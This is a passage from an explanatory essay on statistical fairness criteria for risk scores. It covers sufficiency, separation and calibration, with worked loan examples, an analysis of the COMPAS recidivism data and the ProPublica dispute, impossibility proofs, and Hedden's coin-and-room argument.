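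The two methods also defer decisions on different people. Using two cutoffs defers those with middle scores, whose outcomes are least certain. Equalising the distributions mostly defers defendants with very high or very low scores, because the frequency of those scores differs most between the races. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that this looks counterproductive, but argue that a second process could use these cases to check for systemic bias in the first.

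### The pairs that each group can reach

Benger and Ligett solve the problem without abstention. For each group, they work out the *feasible region*, the set of pairs (p, q) that some rule based on the score, possibly randomized, can achieve. A rule that uses both decisions in every group can satisfy sufficiency only if the groups' feasible regions share a pair.

We can find the region for one group by fixing the share μ of its members who get loans. The bank gets the highest p by lending to the top scorers first and working down, with a lottery at the last score it reaches. Since μ and the base rate are fixed, the highest p comes with the lowest q. Mixing this rule with a pure lottery moves the pair (p, q) in a straight line towards (π, π), so the bank can reach every pair in between. The pairs with the highest p for each μ therefore form an edge that determines the whole region.

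Let s be the score at which the bank draws lots, and let c be the sum of P(t) × (t − s) over all higher scores t, where P(t) is the share of the group with score t. On this part of the edge,

p = s + c/μ and q = ((π − c)p − sπ)/(p − s − c).

For group b and s = 0.5, c is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so q = (0.32p − 0.175)/(p − 0.53). This holds for p between 57.5% and 80%. Below 57.5%, the bank already lends to everyone at 0.5 and some people at 0.2, so the lowest possible q is 20%. The table gives some points on the two edges.

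| p | Lowest q in group a | Lowest q in group b | Lowest common q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 65% | 20% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 71% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 80% | 32.9% | 30% | 32.9% |

For each p, the lowest common q is the larger of the two groups' values. Group b has the larger value when p is 65%, and group a does when p is 80%. The two values are equal when p is 71%.

A pair on the common edge usually lies inside one group's region, and in that group the bank has to give up some of the score's information. At the pair (65%, 27.5%), the bank must lend to 52% of group a, but lending to the top 52% would make p 67.3%, which is too high. Benger and Ligett's construction lowers p by deciding about 11% of cases by lottery, which refuses some people who score 0.8. The rule described earlier achieves the same pair and lends to everyone who scores 0.8, so a pair of rates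 doesn't determine a unique rule.

To choose the best pair, let C be the cost of a loan that ends in default and M the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid. The average cost per applicant is

πM + μ(C − p(C + M)),

where π and μ now refer to all applicants together. For any given μ, a higher p means a lower cost, so the best pair lies on the common edge. If both costs are 1, the formula gives the error rate. At (71%, 29%) it is 0.41 + 0.286 × (1 − 1.42) = 0.29, which matches the accuracy of 71%.

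The best pair depends on how much the bank gains from a repaid loan and loses on a default. Suppose it gains 3 units and loses 2. The expected gain from a loan is then 2 at a score of 0.8, 0.5 at a score of 0.5, and −1 at a score of 0.2. The bank earns 1,100 units with the original cutoff. With the pair (71%, 29%), which lost no accuracy, it earns only 886 because it refuses many profitable applicants at 0.5. The best pair is (57.5%, 20%), which earns the bank 980 even though it had the lowest accuracy of the three repairs.

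Benger and Ligett's algorithm finds the best pair by tracing the common edge. It starts with p at the highest base rate and moves towards the highest value of p that all groups can reach. The edge is made of pieces with simple formulas, and on each piece the two groups' curves cross at most twice, at the roots of a quadratic equation. The lowest loss on a piece is at one of its ends or at the root of another quadratic. The algorithm needs only the calibrated scores, how common each one is in each group, and the groups' sizes, so the decision-maker needn't retrain the model.

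### Who loses out within a group

Baumann and colleagues asked what a decision-maker who wants to maximise profit would do if required to equalise p, q or both. They assumed large groups with people at every probability from 0 to 1.

If only p must be equal, the best rule can be perverse. Once p is fixed, so is the average profit per loan, and the bank wants to make as many loans as it can. If p is above a group's base rate, the bank uses an ordinary cutoff. If p is below the base rate, the bank has to lower the average to p, and it makes the most loans by starting with the group's worst applicants and refusing the best.

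This can happen when one group is much smaller than the other. Baumann and colleagues simulated a bank that earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so its ordinary cutoff is a 30% chance of repayment. The two groups' base rates are 39% and 60%. When the groups are the same size, the best rule with equal p lends to people with more than a 44% chance of repaying in the weaker group and more than an 8% chance in the stronger one, and p is 60%. When the stronger group is only a tenth as large as the weaker one, the bank gives up profit on the small group to protect its business with the larger one. It sets p at 56%, lends to members of the small group with up to an 84% chance of repaying, and refuses those in that group with a higher chance.

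Also requiring equal q rules out this solution, because p then can't lie between the two base rates if both groups receive both decisions. But a rule that satisfies sufficiency can still violate what Baumann and colleagues call *within-group fairness*, which forbids lending to someone while refusing a member of the same group with a higher chance of repaying. The repair with the pair (65%, 27.5%) violates it in group a, where 40 people with a 0.2 chance of repaying get loans and 120 people with a 0.5 chance don't.

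According to Theorem 4 of Baumann and colleagues, the best rules under sufficiency violate within-group fairness in all groups but one. This is because a rule that respects the order of the scores gives a pair on the edge of that group's feasible region, but a pair on one group's edge generally lies inside the other group's region. They note an exception where the edges cross, which the theorem's wording omits. At one such crossing, the pair (71%, 29%), the bank still draws lots among people who score 0.5, but it never lends to someone with a lower score than a refused member of the same group. With more groups, the edges are less likely to all meet at one point.

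Baumann and colleagues also trained their own model on the COMPAS data, in which 40% of white defendants and 49% of non-white defendants reoffended. The positive decision here is detention, so a lower cutoff is harsher. They compared three judgments about how bad mistakes are. Each pair of figures below gives white defendants first and non-white defendants second.

| Judgment about mistakes | Best single cutoff | Resulting p | Resulting q | Best cutoffs with equal p | Best cutoffs with equal q |
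| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both equally bad | 0.50 | 65%, 68% | 30%, 34% | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.57, 0.47 |
| Wrongful detention much worse | 0.85 | 92%, 92% | 38%, 46% | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.62 |
| Wrongful release much worse | 0.15 | 42%, 50% | 11%, 11% | 0.27, 0.05 | 0.16, 0.15 |

The same model can thus appear to satisfy equal p at one cutoff and equal q at another, because the groups' scores have similar distributions above 0.85 and below 0.15. None of the three cutoffs satisfies both conditions. Five of the six rules that enforce equal p or equal q set a lower detention cutoff for non-white defendants than for white defendants. If the judge in the last row enforces equal p, non-white defendants with a risk as low as 6% are detained, while white defendants with a risk of up to 27% stay free.

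### The cost on real data

Benger and Ligett tested their algorithm on credit scores, COMPAS and census data. In the table, the figures before the repair are for white and black people in the first two rows and for men and women in the third.

| Data | p before | q before | p after | q after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FICO credit scores | 91%, 79% | 20%, 13% | 91% | 23% | 88.19% | 86.76% |
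| COMPAS | 66%, 68% | 33%, 36% | 64% | 33% | 66.29% | 65.63% |
| Census income | 80%, 76% | 17%, 14% | 78% | 15% | 81.90% | 81.67% |

Benger and Ligett describe the loss of accuracy, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, as small in a summary for general readers. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so a repair can leave accuracy unchanged and still reduce profit by a fifth, as in the bank example above.

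Accuracy also doesn't show whom the repair harms. FICO scores measure creditworthiness, and the outcome is whether a borrower avoids default. The repaired rule for black applicants is a plain cutoff, with p at 91% instead of 79%. A cutoff can raise p only by becoming stricter, so the lender now approves fewer black applicants. The share of refused black applicants who would have repaid rises from 13% to 23%. Much less changes for white applicants, but no cutoff can produce the required pair for them, so their rule also needs some randomisation.

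For COMPAS, the most accurate sufficient rule labels every black defendant with a score of at least 5 as high risk. For white defendants, the nearest plain cutoff is 6, but the required pair (p, q) lies inside their feasible region, so a cutoff alone cannot achieve it. Benger and Ligett gave each COMPAS score the reoffending rate of black and white defendants combined and assumed that this rate was correct for both groups, so the experiment tests the algorithm more than the fairness of its results on real defendants. If the assumption is wrong, the true values of p and q will differ between the groups.

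The same method can also find the sufficient rule whose error rates come closest to satisfying separation. On the FICO data, this rule is 86.59% accurate, almost the same as the most accurate sufficient rule. On COMPAS, it is 65.26% accurate and keeps the original cutoff for black defendants, with p at 68% and q at 36%.

The census experiment is more realistic because the researchers had to train and calibrate a model themselves. They predicted which Californians earned more than $50,000 a year, sorted the predictions for each sex into 100 bins, and replaced each prediction with the share of people in its bin who actually earned that much. Across 100 random divisions of the data, the average gap in p between men and women fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in q fell from 3.3 to 0.4.

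Small gaps remained because the calibration was only approximate. Suppose every score is within ε of the true rate in each group. Since p and q are averages of scores, each is off by at most ε in either group, and so can differ between groups by at most 2ε. In the census experiment, the gaps were still typically below one percentage point with only a tenth of the calibration data.

### More groups

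Every additional group can shrink the set of common pairs, especially if the score is a weak predictor for its members. Suppose the bank adds a third group of 1,000, with 100 people at 0.8, 800 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.2. Half of this group would repay, so p must now be above 50%. But q must stay below group b's base rate of 35%, and in the new group that is possible only if p is at most 53.75%.

The most accurate common pair is p = 53.3% and q = 20%, which requires the bank to lend to 81% of group a, 45% of group b and 90% of the new group. Accuracy across the three groups is 60.8%, compared with 66% for a single cutoff at 0.5 and 56% for refusing everyone. If the bank adds a fourth group with a base rate of 60%, no common pair remains, and the bank can satisfy sufficiency only by giving everyone in some group the same decision.

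Approximate equality can also be hard to achieve alongside other criteria. The experiments in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) added equal q to a list of criteria that already included equal p and equal true positive rates, the shares of people with the outcome who get the positive decision. With a tolerance of 0.05, often no rule met all the criteria, so the researchers doubled the tolerance to 0.10 and dropped two other criteria, equal selection rates and equal false positive rates. This is weaker evidence that sufficiency itself is hard to achieve, since equal true positive rates are part of separation. For decisions that involve many groups, Benger and Ligett suggest looking for rules that minimize the differences in p and q when those differences cannot be zero.

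## What did the study of recidivism prediction show?

The public dispute over these criteria began with COMPAS, the risk score on which Canetti and colleagues tested their decision rules. In Broward County, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the COMPAS software turns their answers into scores. Scores from 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

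The dispute started in 2016 with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, had obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and matched them with criminal records. They counted defendants as recidivists if the police arrested them again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations. They merged the medium and high scores into one category, "higher risk". Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

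These are error rates, so the complaint was that COMPAS fails separation. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the positive predictive value p was about the same for both races. The criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel made a related reply in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which compared how often people with the same label were arrested again.

| Label | Any new arrest, white | Any new arrest, black | Violent offence, white | Violent offence, black |
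| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |

Flores and colleagues describe the rates for any arrest as somewhat similar. They also fitted regression models and found that race had no significant effect on re-arrest once the model included the score, age and sex. But sufficiency holds only the score fixed. A model that also holds age and sex fixed does not test sufficiency, because it can show no effect of race even if black and white defendants with the same score have different re-arrest rates. For violent offences, the raw rates for black and white defendants with a high label differ by nine percentage points.

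They also objected that COMPAS estimates risk in three categories and was never meant to give a yes-or-no prediction. That is a fair point about the product, but the difference in error rates remains. When ProPublica counted only the "high" label as a positive, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled high risk.

### What the counts show

Chouldechova worked with the same records, restricted to 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, 6,150 in all. Within two years, the police re-arrested 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones. ProPublica had published the counts behind the error rates:

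| | Black, re-arrested | Black, not re-arrested | White, re-arrested | White, not re-arrested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium or high score | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Low score | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |

Downey (2018) recomputed these counts from the raw file and got the same numbers, which confirms the arithmetic but not the accuracy of the file. ProPublica estimated that about 4% of its matches between scores and criminal records were wrong. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, examined the dates when defendants were scored and found an important problem in the two-year data, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

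With "medium or high" as the positive decision, the counts give these rates.

| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate, π | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate, μ | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Positive predictive value, p | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False omission rate, q | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The gap in p is 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 8, which is close to predictive parity in Chouldechova's narrow sense. The gap in q is 6.1 points, with an interval from 3 to 9. This is too large to attribute to chance, so the yes-or-no label fails full sufficiency. A black defendant with a low score has a 35% chance of re-arrest, compared with 29% for a white defendant.

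Black defendants have a higher re-arrest rate than white defendants at both values of the label. If anything, the label understates black defendants' risk of re-arrest relative to white defendants', which is the opposite of what one might infer from the error rates.

Part of the failure comes from merging scores. Among defendants who score 5 or more, 47% of the black defendants and 32% of the white ones score 8 or more. In the whole file, 71% of people labeled high and 54% of those labeled medium are arrested again. The difference in mix alone would make p about 2.6 points higher for black defendants, which is most of the gap. Merging the low scores causes the same problem, since 43% of the white defendants in that category have the lowest possible score, compared with 26% of the black defendants.

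The unmerged scores are better calibrated. Chouldechova finds that COMPAS is approximately calibrated by race, meaning that black and white defendants are re-arrested at similar rates at each of the ten scores. Downey agrees, but notes that black defendants with scores of 3 and 4 were re-arrested more often than white defendants with the same scores, a difference that may be due to chance.

The scores are clearly not calibrated between men and women. Downey found that women were substantially less likely to be re-arrested than men with the same score, and that women's scores were one or two points higher than those of men with the same actual risk. Northpointe offers a separate version of its tool for women, but ProPublica reports that Broward County did not use it.

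### Every cutoff from 0 to 9

Chouldechova also plots p for both races at every cutoff from 0 to 9, where a defendant counts as high risk if the score is above the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0, everyone is high risk, so p is the base rate, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Raising the cutoff narrows the gap, and Chouldechova considers predictive parity satisfied at cutoffs of 4 and above.

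The plot shows only p, but q also differs between the groups at high cutoffs. At a cutoff of 9, only the 286 black and 64 white defendants who score 10 are high risk, so q must be close to each group's base rate. Even if every black defendant with a score of 10 had a new arrest and no white one did, q would be 47% for black defendants and 40% for white ones. The rule has predictive parity at this cutoff but misses sufficiency by at least seven points.

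Some critics thought a cutoff of 4 was too low and suggested 7. Chouldechova shows that the error rates differ considerably at 7 too. A high cutoff is also hard to justify given published estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as flagging someone who would not reoffend. At a ratio of 2.6, the least harmful policy would be to flag anyone with more than a 28% chance of reoffending.

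### Why equal p forces unequal error rates

Chouldechova's main result is an identity that connects the base rate, p and the two error rates. Write FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. The people who are labelled high risk and do reoffend are a share μp of the group. They are also the reoffenders whom the label catches, so

μp = π(1 − FNR).

Likewise, the people who are labelled high risk and don't reoffend are a share

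μ(1 − p) = (1 − π)FPR.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes μ, and rearranging gives

FPR = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − p)/p] × (1 − FNR).

If p is the same in two groups, so is the middle factor, but the first factor, the odds of the outcome, differs whenever the base rates do. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the odds are 1.04 and 0.64. If p is 60% and the false negative rate is 40% in both groups, the false positive rate must be 1.04 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 42% in the group with the higher base rate and 0.64 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 26% in the other.

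If a designer required a false positive rate of 26% in both groups, the false negative rate in the first group would have to rise from 40% to 63%. Chouldechova calculates a similar rise for the COMPAS data. If p for black defendants were 59%, as it is for white defendants, matching the false positive rates would require the false negative rate for black defendants to rise from 28% to around 70%. The remaining option is to let p differ, for example by using a separate cutoff for each race, and Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in some cases. If black defendants had the error rates that white defendants have now, p would be 70% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, and q would be 40% and 29%, respectively.

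Equal p alone doesn't determine which group has the higher false positive rate, because the false negative rates can also vary. Full sufficiency, which makes both p and q equal across groups, does determine it when p is above q. The group with the higher base rate, π, then has the higher selection rate, μ = (π − q)/(p − q). Because its π and μ are both higher, its false positive rate, μ(1 − p)/(1 − π), is higher and its false negative rate, (1 − μ)q/π, is lower. The only exceptions are when p is 100%, which makes both groups' false positive rates zero, or when q is zero, which makes both groups' false negative rates zero.

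Downey considered a hypothetical label for which p is 61% and q is 31% for each race, the same as for all defendants in the file. Such a label would satisfy sufficiency exactly.

| | Black, actual | White, actual | Black, sufficient label | White, sufficient label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% | 67% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 53% | 17% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 20% | 58% |

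The differences in error rates that ProPublica criticised would be larger if the test had equal predictive values across groups. Downey calls the actual test "tempered" because its error rates respond less to the difference in base rates than they would if its predictive values were equal.

### What unequal error rates do to penalties

To see who bears the cost of the errors, Chouldechova models a court that gives a penalty between a minimum, t_min, and a maximum, t_max. Everyone labelled high risk gets the maximum, and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average penalty is t_min plus the false positive rate times the range. The difference between black and white defendants in this position is therefore

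(t_max − t_min) × (FPR for black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

Among people who will reoffend, the average penalty depends on how many of them the label catches, and the difference is

(t_max − t_min) × (FNR for white defendants − FNR for black defendants).

If the penalties are zero and twelve months in jail, the COMPAS error rates give these averages:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
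| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will not reoffend | 5.4 months | 2.8 months | 2.6 months |
| Will reoffend | 8.6 months | 6.3 months | 2.4 months |

Black defendants receive harsher sentences on average than white defendants, both among those who reoffend and among those who do not. Chouldechova calls this disparate impact, an unintended and disproportionate adverse effect of a policy on one group. A score with predictive parity can produce it even when no one considers race in sentencing.

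Chouldechova found that false positive rates still differed considerably between black and white defendants with similar numbers of prior offences. Among all defendants without a new arrest, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

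A simulation using sentence ranges from Pennsylvania showed the same pattern. The pattern held under both the two-penalty rule and a rule that raises the sentence gradually with the score, so it doesn't depend on a sharp cutoff. There were too few cases to tell whether it held for the most serious class of charges. The simulation assigned every defendant the same prior record when looking up the sentence range, because the data did not allow a reliable classification. It is therefore more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for estimating real sentences.

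Whether a high-risk label helps or harms people depends on how it is used. American federal courts use another risk score, the PCRA, to decide which offenders should get more support and supervision after conviction. When a high score brings help, a higher false positive rate means more people receive help they did not need.

### When sufficiency and separation can both hold

The identity rules out equal p together with equal error rates, apart from special cases. A short argument from Bayes' rule shows exactly what the special cases are, for a score with any number of values. In group a, the odds of the outcome among people with score r are

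[πₐ/(1 − πₐ)] × [P(R = r | Y = 1, A = a)/P(R = r | Y = 0, A = a)].

1. Under separation, the second factor is the same in every group, because people with the same outcome receive each score at the same rate.
2. Under sufficiency, the product is the same in every group, because it depends only on the share of people at r who have the outcome.
3. If the base rates differ, the first factor is not the same. The products can then be equal only if the second factor is zero or infinite, which means that either nobody or everybody with score r has the outcome.

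Step 2 requires every score to occur in both groups, which separation guarantees as long as both groups include people with and without the outcome. The argument applies to every score, so each score must predict the outcome with certainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with unequal base rates, sufficiency and separation can therefore both hold only if the prediction is perfect.

The textbook reaches this conclusion through two propositions with different assumptions. Proposition 4 of *Classification* assumes that every combination of group, outcome and score occurs, so no score determines the outcome. It covers outcomes with more than two values. Proposition 5 covers yes-or-no decisions and assumes only that the rule produces some false positives.

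Proposition 5 does not cover a rule with false negatives but no false positives, but the argument from Bayes' rule does. Suppose a court labels 60% of future reoffenders in each group high risk, and nobody else. Everyone labelled high risk reoffends, so p is 100% in both groups, and the error rates are also equal. But if the base rates are 51% and 39%, then 29% of the people labelled low risk in the first group will reoffend, compared with 20% in the second, so sufficiency fails.

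With three or more labels, an imperfect decision can satisfy both criteria, as in the earlier example of a judge who detains minor and violent offenders alike. Benger and Ligett give a similar example with eight labels in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*.

### Why average scores conflict too

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version of the conflict using a much weaker condition than separation. It requires only that the two groups have the same average score among people with the outcome and the same average score among people without it. The distribution of scores may still differ between the groups.

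Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a simple geometric proof. Take a score calibrated by group. Among people who score s, a share s have the outcome, and their score falls short of 1 by 1 − s. The other 1 − s don't have it, and their score is above 0 by s. Both kinds of error therefore add up to s(1 − s) at each score. Averaging over the whole group gives

π × (average shortfall among people with the outcome) = (1 − π) × (average score among people without it).

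On a graph of one error against the other, each group's calibrated scores lie on a line through the origin with slope (1 − π)/π, where π is the group's base rate. For base rates of 51% and 39%, the slopes are 0.96 and 1.56. The lines meet only at the origin, where both errors are zero and prediction is perfect.

The same picture shows that one of the two averages can be equal across the groups. Suppose a calibrated score averages 0.36 among black defendants who won't reoffend and 0.30 among white defendants who won't. If nobody can improve the score for black defendants, the only way to make these averages equal is to make the score for white defendants worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of a random share of white defendants with the group's base rate, 0.39. Here that share is two thirds, since two thirds of 0.39 plus one third of 0.30 is 0.36.

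The scores remain calibrated, but the gap between the two groups' average scores widens among people who will reoffend. Their average is 0.65 for black defendants, while for white defendants it falls from 0.53 to 0.44. The method would have failed if the average among black non-reoffenders had been 0.40, because calibrated scores for people who don't reoffend can't average more than their group's base rate. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method does better than this random withholding, and they expect most practitioners to object to it.

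### A calibrated score behind an equal-error decision

The impossibility results apply sufficiency and separation to the same R. A court could instead require the score to satisfy sufficiency and the decision based on it to satisfy separation. Lazar and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Resolution in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when this is possible for a decision-maker who uses the same cutoff for everyone.

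Suppose 51% of one group and 39% of another will reoffend, and a rule labels 60% of future reoffenders and 25% of everyone else in each group high risk. The rule satisfies separation because these two rates are the same in both groups. In the first group, 71% of people labeled high risk and 36% of those labeled low risk reoffend, compared with 61% and 25% in the second. If each person's score is the reoffending rate for their group and label, the score is calibrated within each group. A judge who detains everyone with a score above 0.5 then detains exactly the people the original rule labels high risk.

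Lazar and Vijaykumar prove that this works if and only if, in every group, p is at or above the judge's cutoff and q is below it. In the example, any cutoff above 0.36 and up to 0.61 works. A judge who thinks a wrongful detention is three times as bad as a wrongful release should use a cutoff of 0.75, and would then release everyone. Better data can help, because more accurate predictions make more pairs of error rates possible in both groups.

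The example reconciles less than it seems to, because no score value occurs in both groups, leaving nothing to compare in a test of sufficiency. Lazar and Vijaykumar's method then searches for the most informative score that leads to the chosen error rates, and that score may have more values than the one in the example. But whatever the score, the detention decision itself still fails sufficiency, since 71% of detainees in one group would reoffend and 61% in the other.

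### Measuring the trade-off

If exact equality is impossible, one can still measure how close a rule comes to each criterion. Benger and Ligett do this with a family of statistics that includes mutual information. Mutual information, I, is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The deviation from sufficiency is I(A;Y | R), which is how much knowing the group A reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y once the decision R is known. The deviation from separation is I(A;R | Y).

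Applied to the COMPAS counts, these formulas give the following values in bits, the usual unit of information.

| Decision | Deviation from sufficiency | Deviation from separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same label for everyone | 0.010 | 0 |
| COMPAS, medium or high against low | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, the COMPAS label is far closer to satisfying sufficiency than separation. Its deviation from sufficiency is about one fifth that of a constant decision.

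If the court hides the label for a random half of defendants and records "no label" for them, both deviations are halfway between those in the first two rows, at 0.006 for sufficiency and 0.016 for separation. Because rules can be mixed in this way, the set of achievable pairs is convex. Benger and Ligett prove that if the data already contain everything the group could add to the prediction, the best achievable pairs form a convex curve that falls to zero deviation from sufficiency. Near that end of the curve, a small increase in deviation from sufficiency can bring a comparatively large reduction in deviation from separation. They illustrate the curve with simulations, not court data, so the size of the reduction for a real risk score is still unknown.

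Their proofs also contain an identity that links the two deviations:

I(A;Y | R) − I(A;R | Y) = I(A;Y) − I(A;R).

For group A, decision R and outcome Y, mutual information I satisfies I(A;Y|R) − I(A;R|Y) = I(A;Y) − I(A;R). For COMPAS, the values are 0.002 − 0.032 = 0.010 − 0.040, so the label carries four times as much information about a defendant's race as re-arrest does. If a rule satisfies sufficiency, I(A;Y|R) is zero, so I(A;R) must be at least as large as I(A;Y). A decision based on data X can't carry more information about the group than X does. Benger and Ligett conclude that if I(A;X) is smaller than I(A;Y), no rule based on X can satisfy sufficiency. Removing race and everything that correlates with it from a risk score's inputs can therefore make sufficiency impossible.

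Like the usual measure of multicalibration error, these deviations give little weight to small groups.

### When re-arrest is a biased record

All these comparisons use re-arrest as the outcome, but a court wants to know about reoffending. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation and cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. Many people with Y = 0 in the data may have reoffended without being arrested. Flores and colleagues also list their reliance on new arrests as a limitation.

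Equal re-arrest rates at a given score mean equal reoffending rates only if the police catch the same share of reoffenders with that score in both groups. Suppose 30% of both black and white defendants with a certain score are re-arrested, but the police catch 60% of the black reoffenders and 50% of the white ones. The true reoffending rates at that score are then 50% for black defendants and 60% for white defendants. The score passes the test for re-arrest but fails it for reoffending, because it exaggerates the risk of black defendants compared with white ones.

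The Broward counts show how much this could matter. Suppose, as an extreme case, that black and white defendants reoffend equally often and the whole difference in their re-arrest rates comes from policing. Suppose the police catch 70% of white reoffenders and 91% of black reoffenders, whatever their score, and never arrest an innocent person.

| Rate | Black, recorded | White, recorded | Black, in this case | White, in this case |
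| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 56% | 56% |
| Positive predictive value, p | 63% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| False omission rate, q | 35% | 29% | 38% | 41% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 42% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 48% |

p is no longer approximately equal for the two groups, and a higher-risk label now overstates the danger from black defendants by 15 percentage points relative to white defendants. The gap in false positive rates also grows, because many of the white defendants counted as false positives had reoffended without being arrested. The false negative rates stay the same, because under these assumptions the reoffenders whom the police catch have the same mix of scores as those they miss.

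This case is hypothetical, and the arrest data cannot show whether it is close to the truth. If the police caught a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, the correction would go the other way. An auditor would need other evidence of offending, or at least a credible estimate of how often offenders in each group escape arrest.

Separation has the same problem, because it uses the same Y. *Classification* argues that satisfying separation "with respect to an inadequate target variable does no good", and extends the concern to all supervised learning. It adds that if people can't agree on an adequate outcome to predict, the right response may be to stop using such predictions.

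## Does fairness require sufficiency?

Even flawless records of who reoffends and who repays would not settle whether a fair decision must satisfy sufficiency. The usual argument that it must is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Suppose a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% risk of reoffending among white defendants but a 60% risk among black defendants. A judge who detains everyone at 0.7 is then detaining black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants. A judge who notices this has a reason to take each defendant's race into account when interpreting the score, which Pleiss and colleagues consider a highly undesirable incentive.

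Predictive parity applies the same idea to yes-or-no decisions. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) interprets it as the requirement that "similar individuals who are awarded similarly should be similarly deserving." The word "deserving" adds a moral claim to the formula, which only compares how often borrowers repay or defendants reoffend.

### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden gives the best-known argument about which statistical criteria fairness requires. He looks for a clearly fair algorithm and asks which criteria it can violate, because any criterion that a fair algorithm can violate is not necessary for fairness.

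1. Each person receives a coin at random. The coins are biased, and each has a label that gives its true chance of landing heads.
2. Each person then goes at random to room A or room B. The rooms play the part of social groups.
3. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It copies the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.
4. The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the one fact that matters, and no other method can be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair.

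Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, the rates are as follows.

| Rate | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate, π | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Selection rate, μ | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
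| Positive predictive value, p | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False omission rate, q | 1/8 = 12.5% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |

Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers from the literature, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups. The scores are calibrated in each room because the labels are true. But the yes-or-no predictions have unequal p and unequal q, so they fail sufficiency. The base rates are equal, so this failure comes entirely from the cutoff. The argument is therefore a case for calibration of scores and against the corresponding requirement for decisions.

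One could object that these predictions can't be unfair to anyone because they have no consequences. Hedden replies that anyone who makes this objection already accepts his claim that the algorithm is fair. He adds that one could attach payoffs to the predictions without making them unfair to anyone on the basis of their room.

Assigning people to rooms at random limits what the example shows about real groups. There are about 138 billion ways to choose which 20 of the 40 people go to room A, and only one gives the room exactly these coins. With thousands of people in each room, chance would almost never produce gaps this large. Hedden needs only a possible case to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. But a large gap between races or sexes needs an explanation, and Hedden accepts that violating the other criteria may be some evidence of unfairness.

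Hedden's positive case for calibration is more tentative. His example does not rule calibration out, and he finds it "intuitively compelling" because without it the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. In a footnote, he adds that fairness may require only sufficiency, and that the further requirement that the rate equal the score concerns accuracy. Another footnote describes a case where calibration conflicts with the rule against using group membership. If the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A is known to have a coin with bias 0.1 and everyone in room B one with bias 0.3, the scores can be calibrated in each room only if they depend on the room. Hedden would rather give up the rule than calibration.

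### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the verdict about the coins but deny that it applies to most real predictions. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin repeatedly, but a court can't repeatedly release the same defendant, so the makers of a tool like COMPAS have to study what other defendants did. An insurer could base a driver's premium on that driver's own record, or on the accidents of other people of the same age and sex, in which case the driver pays for what other people did.

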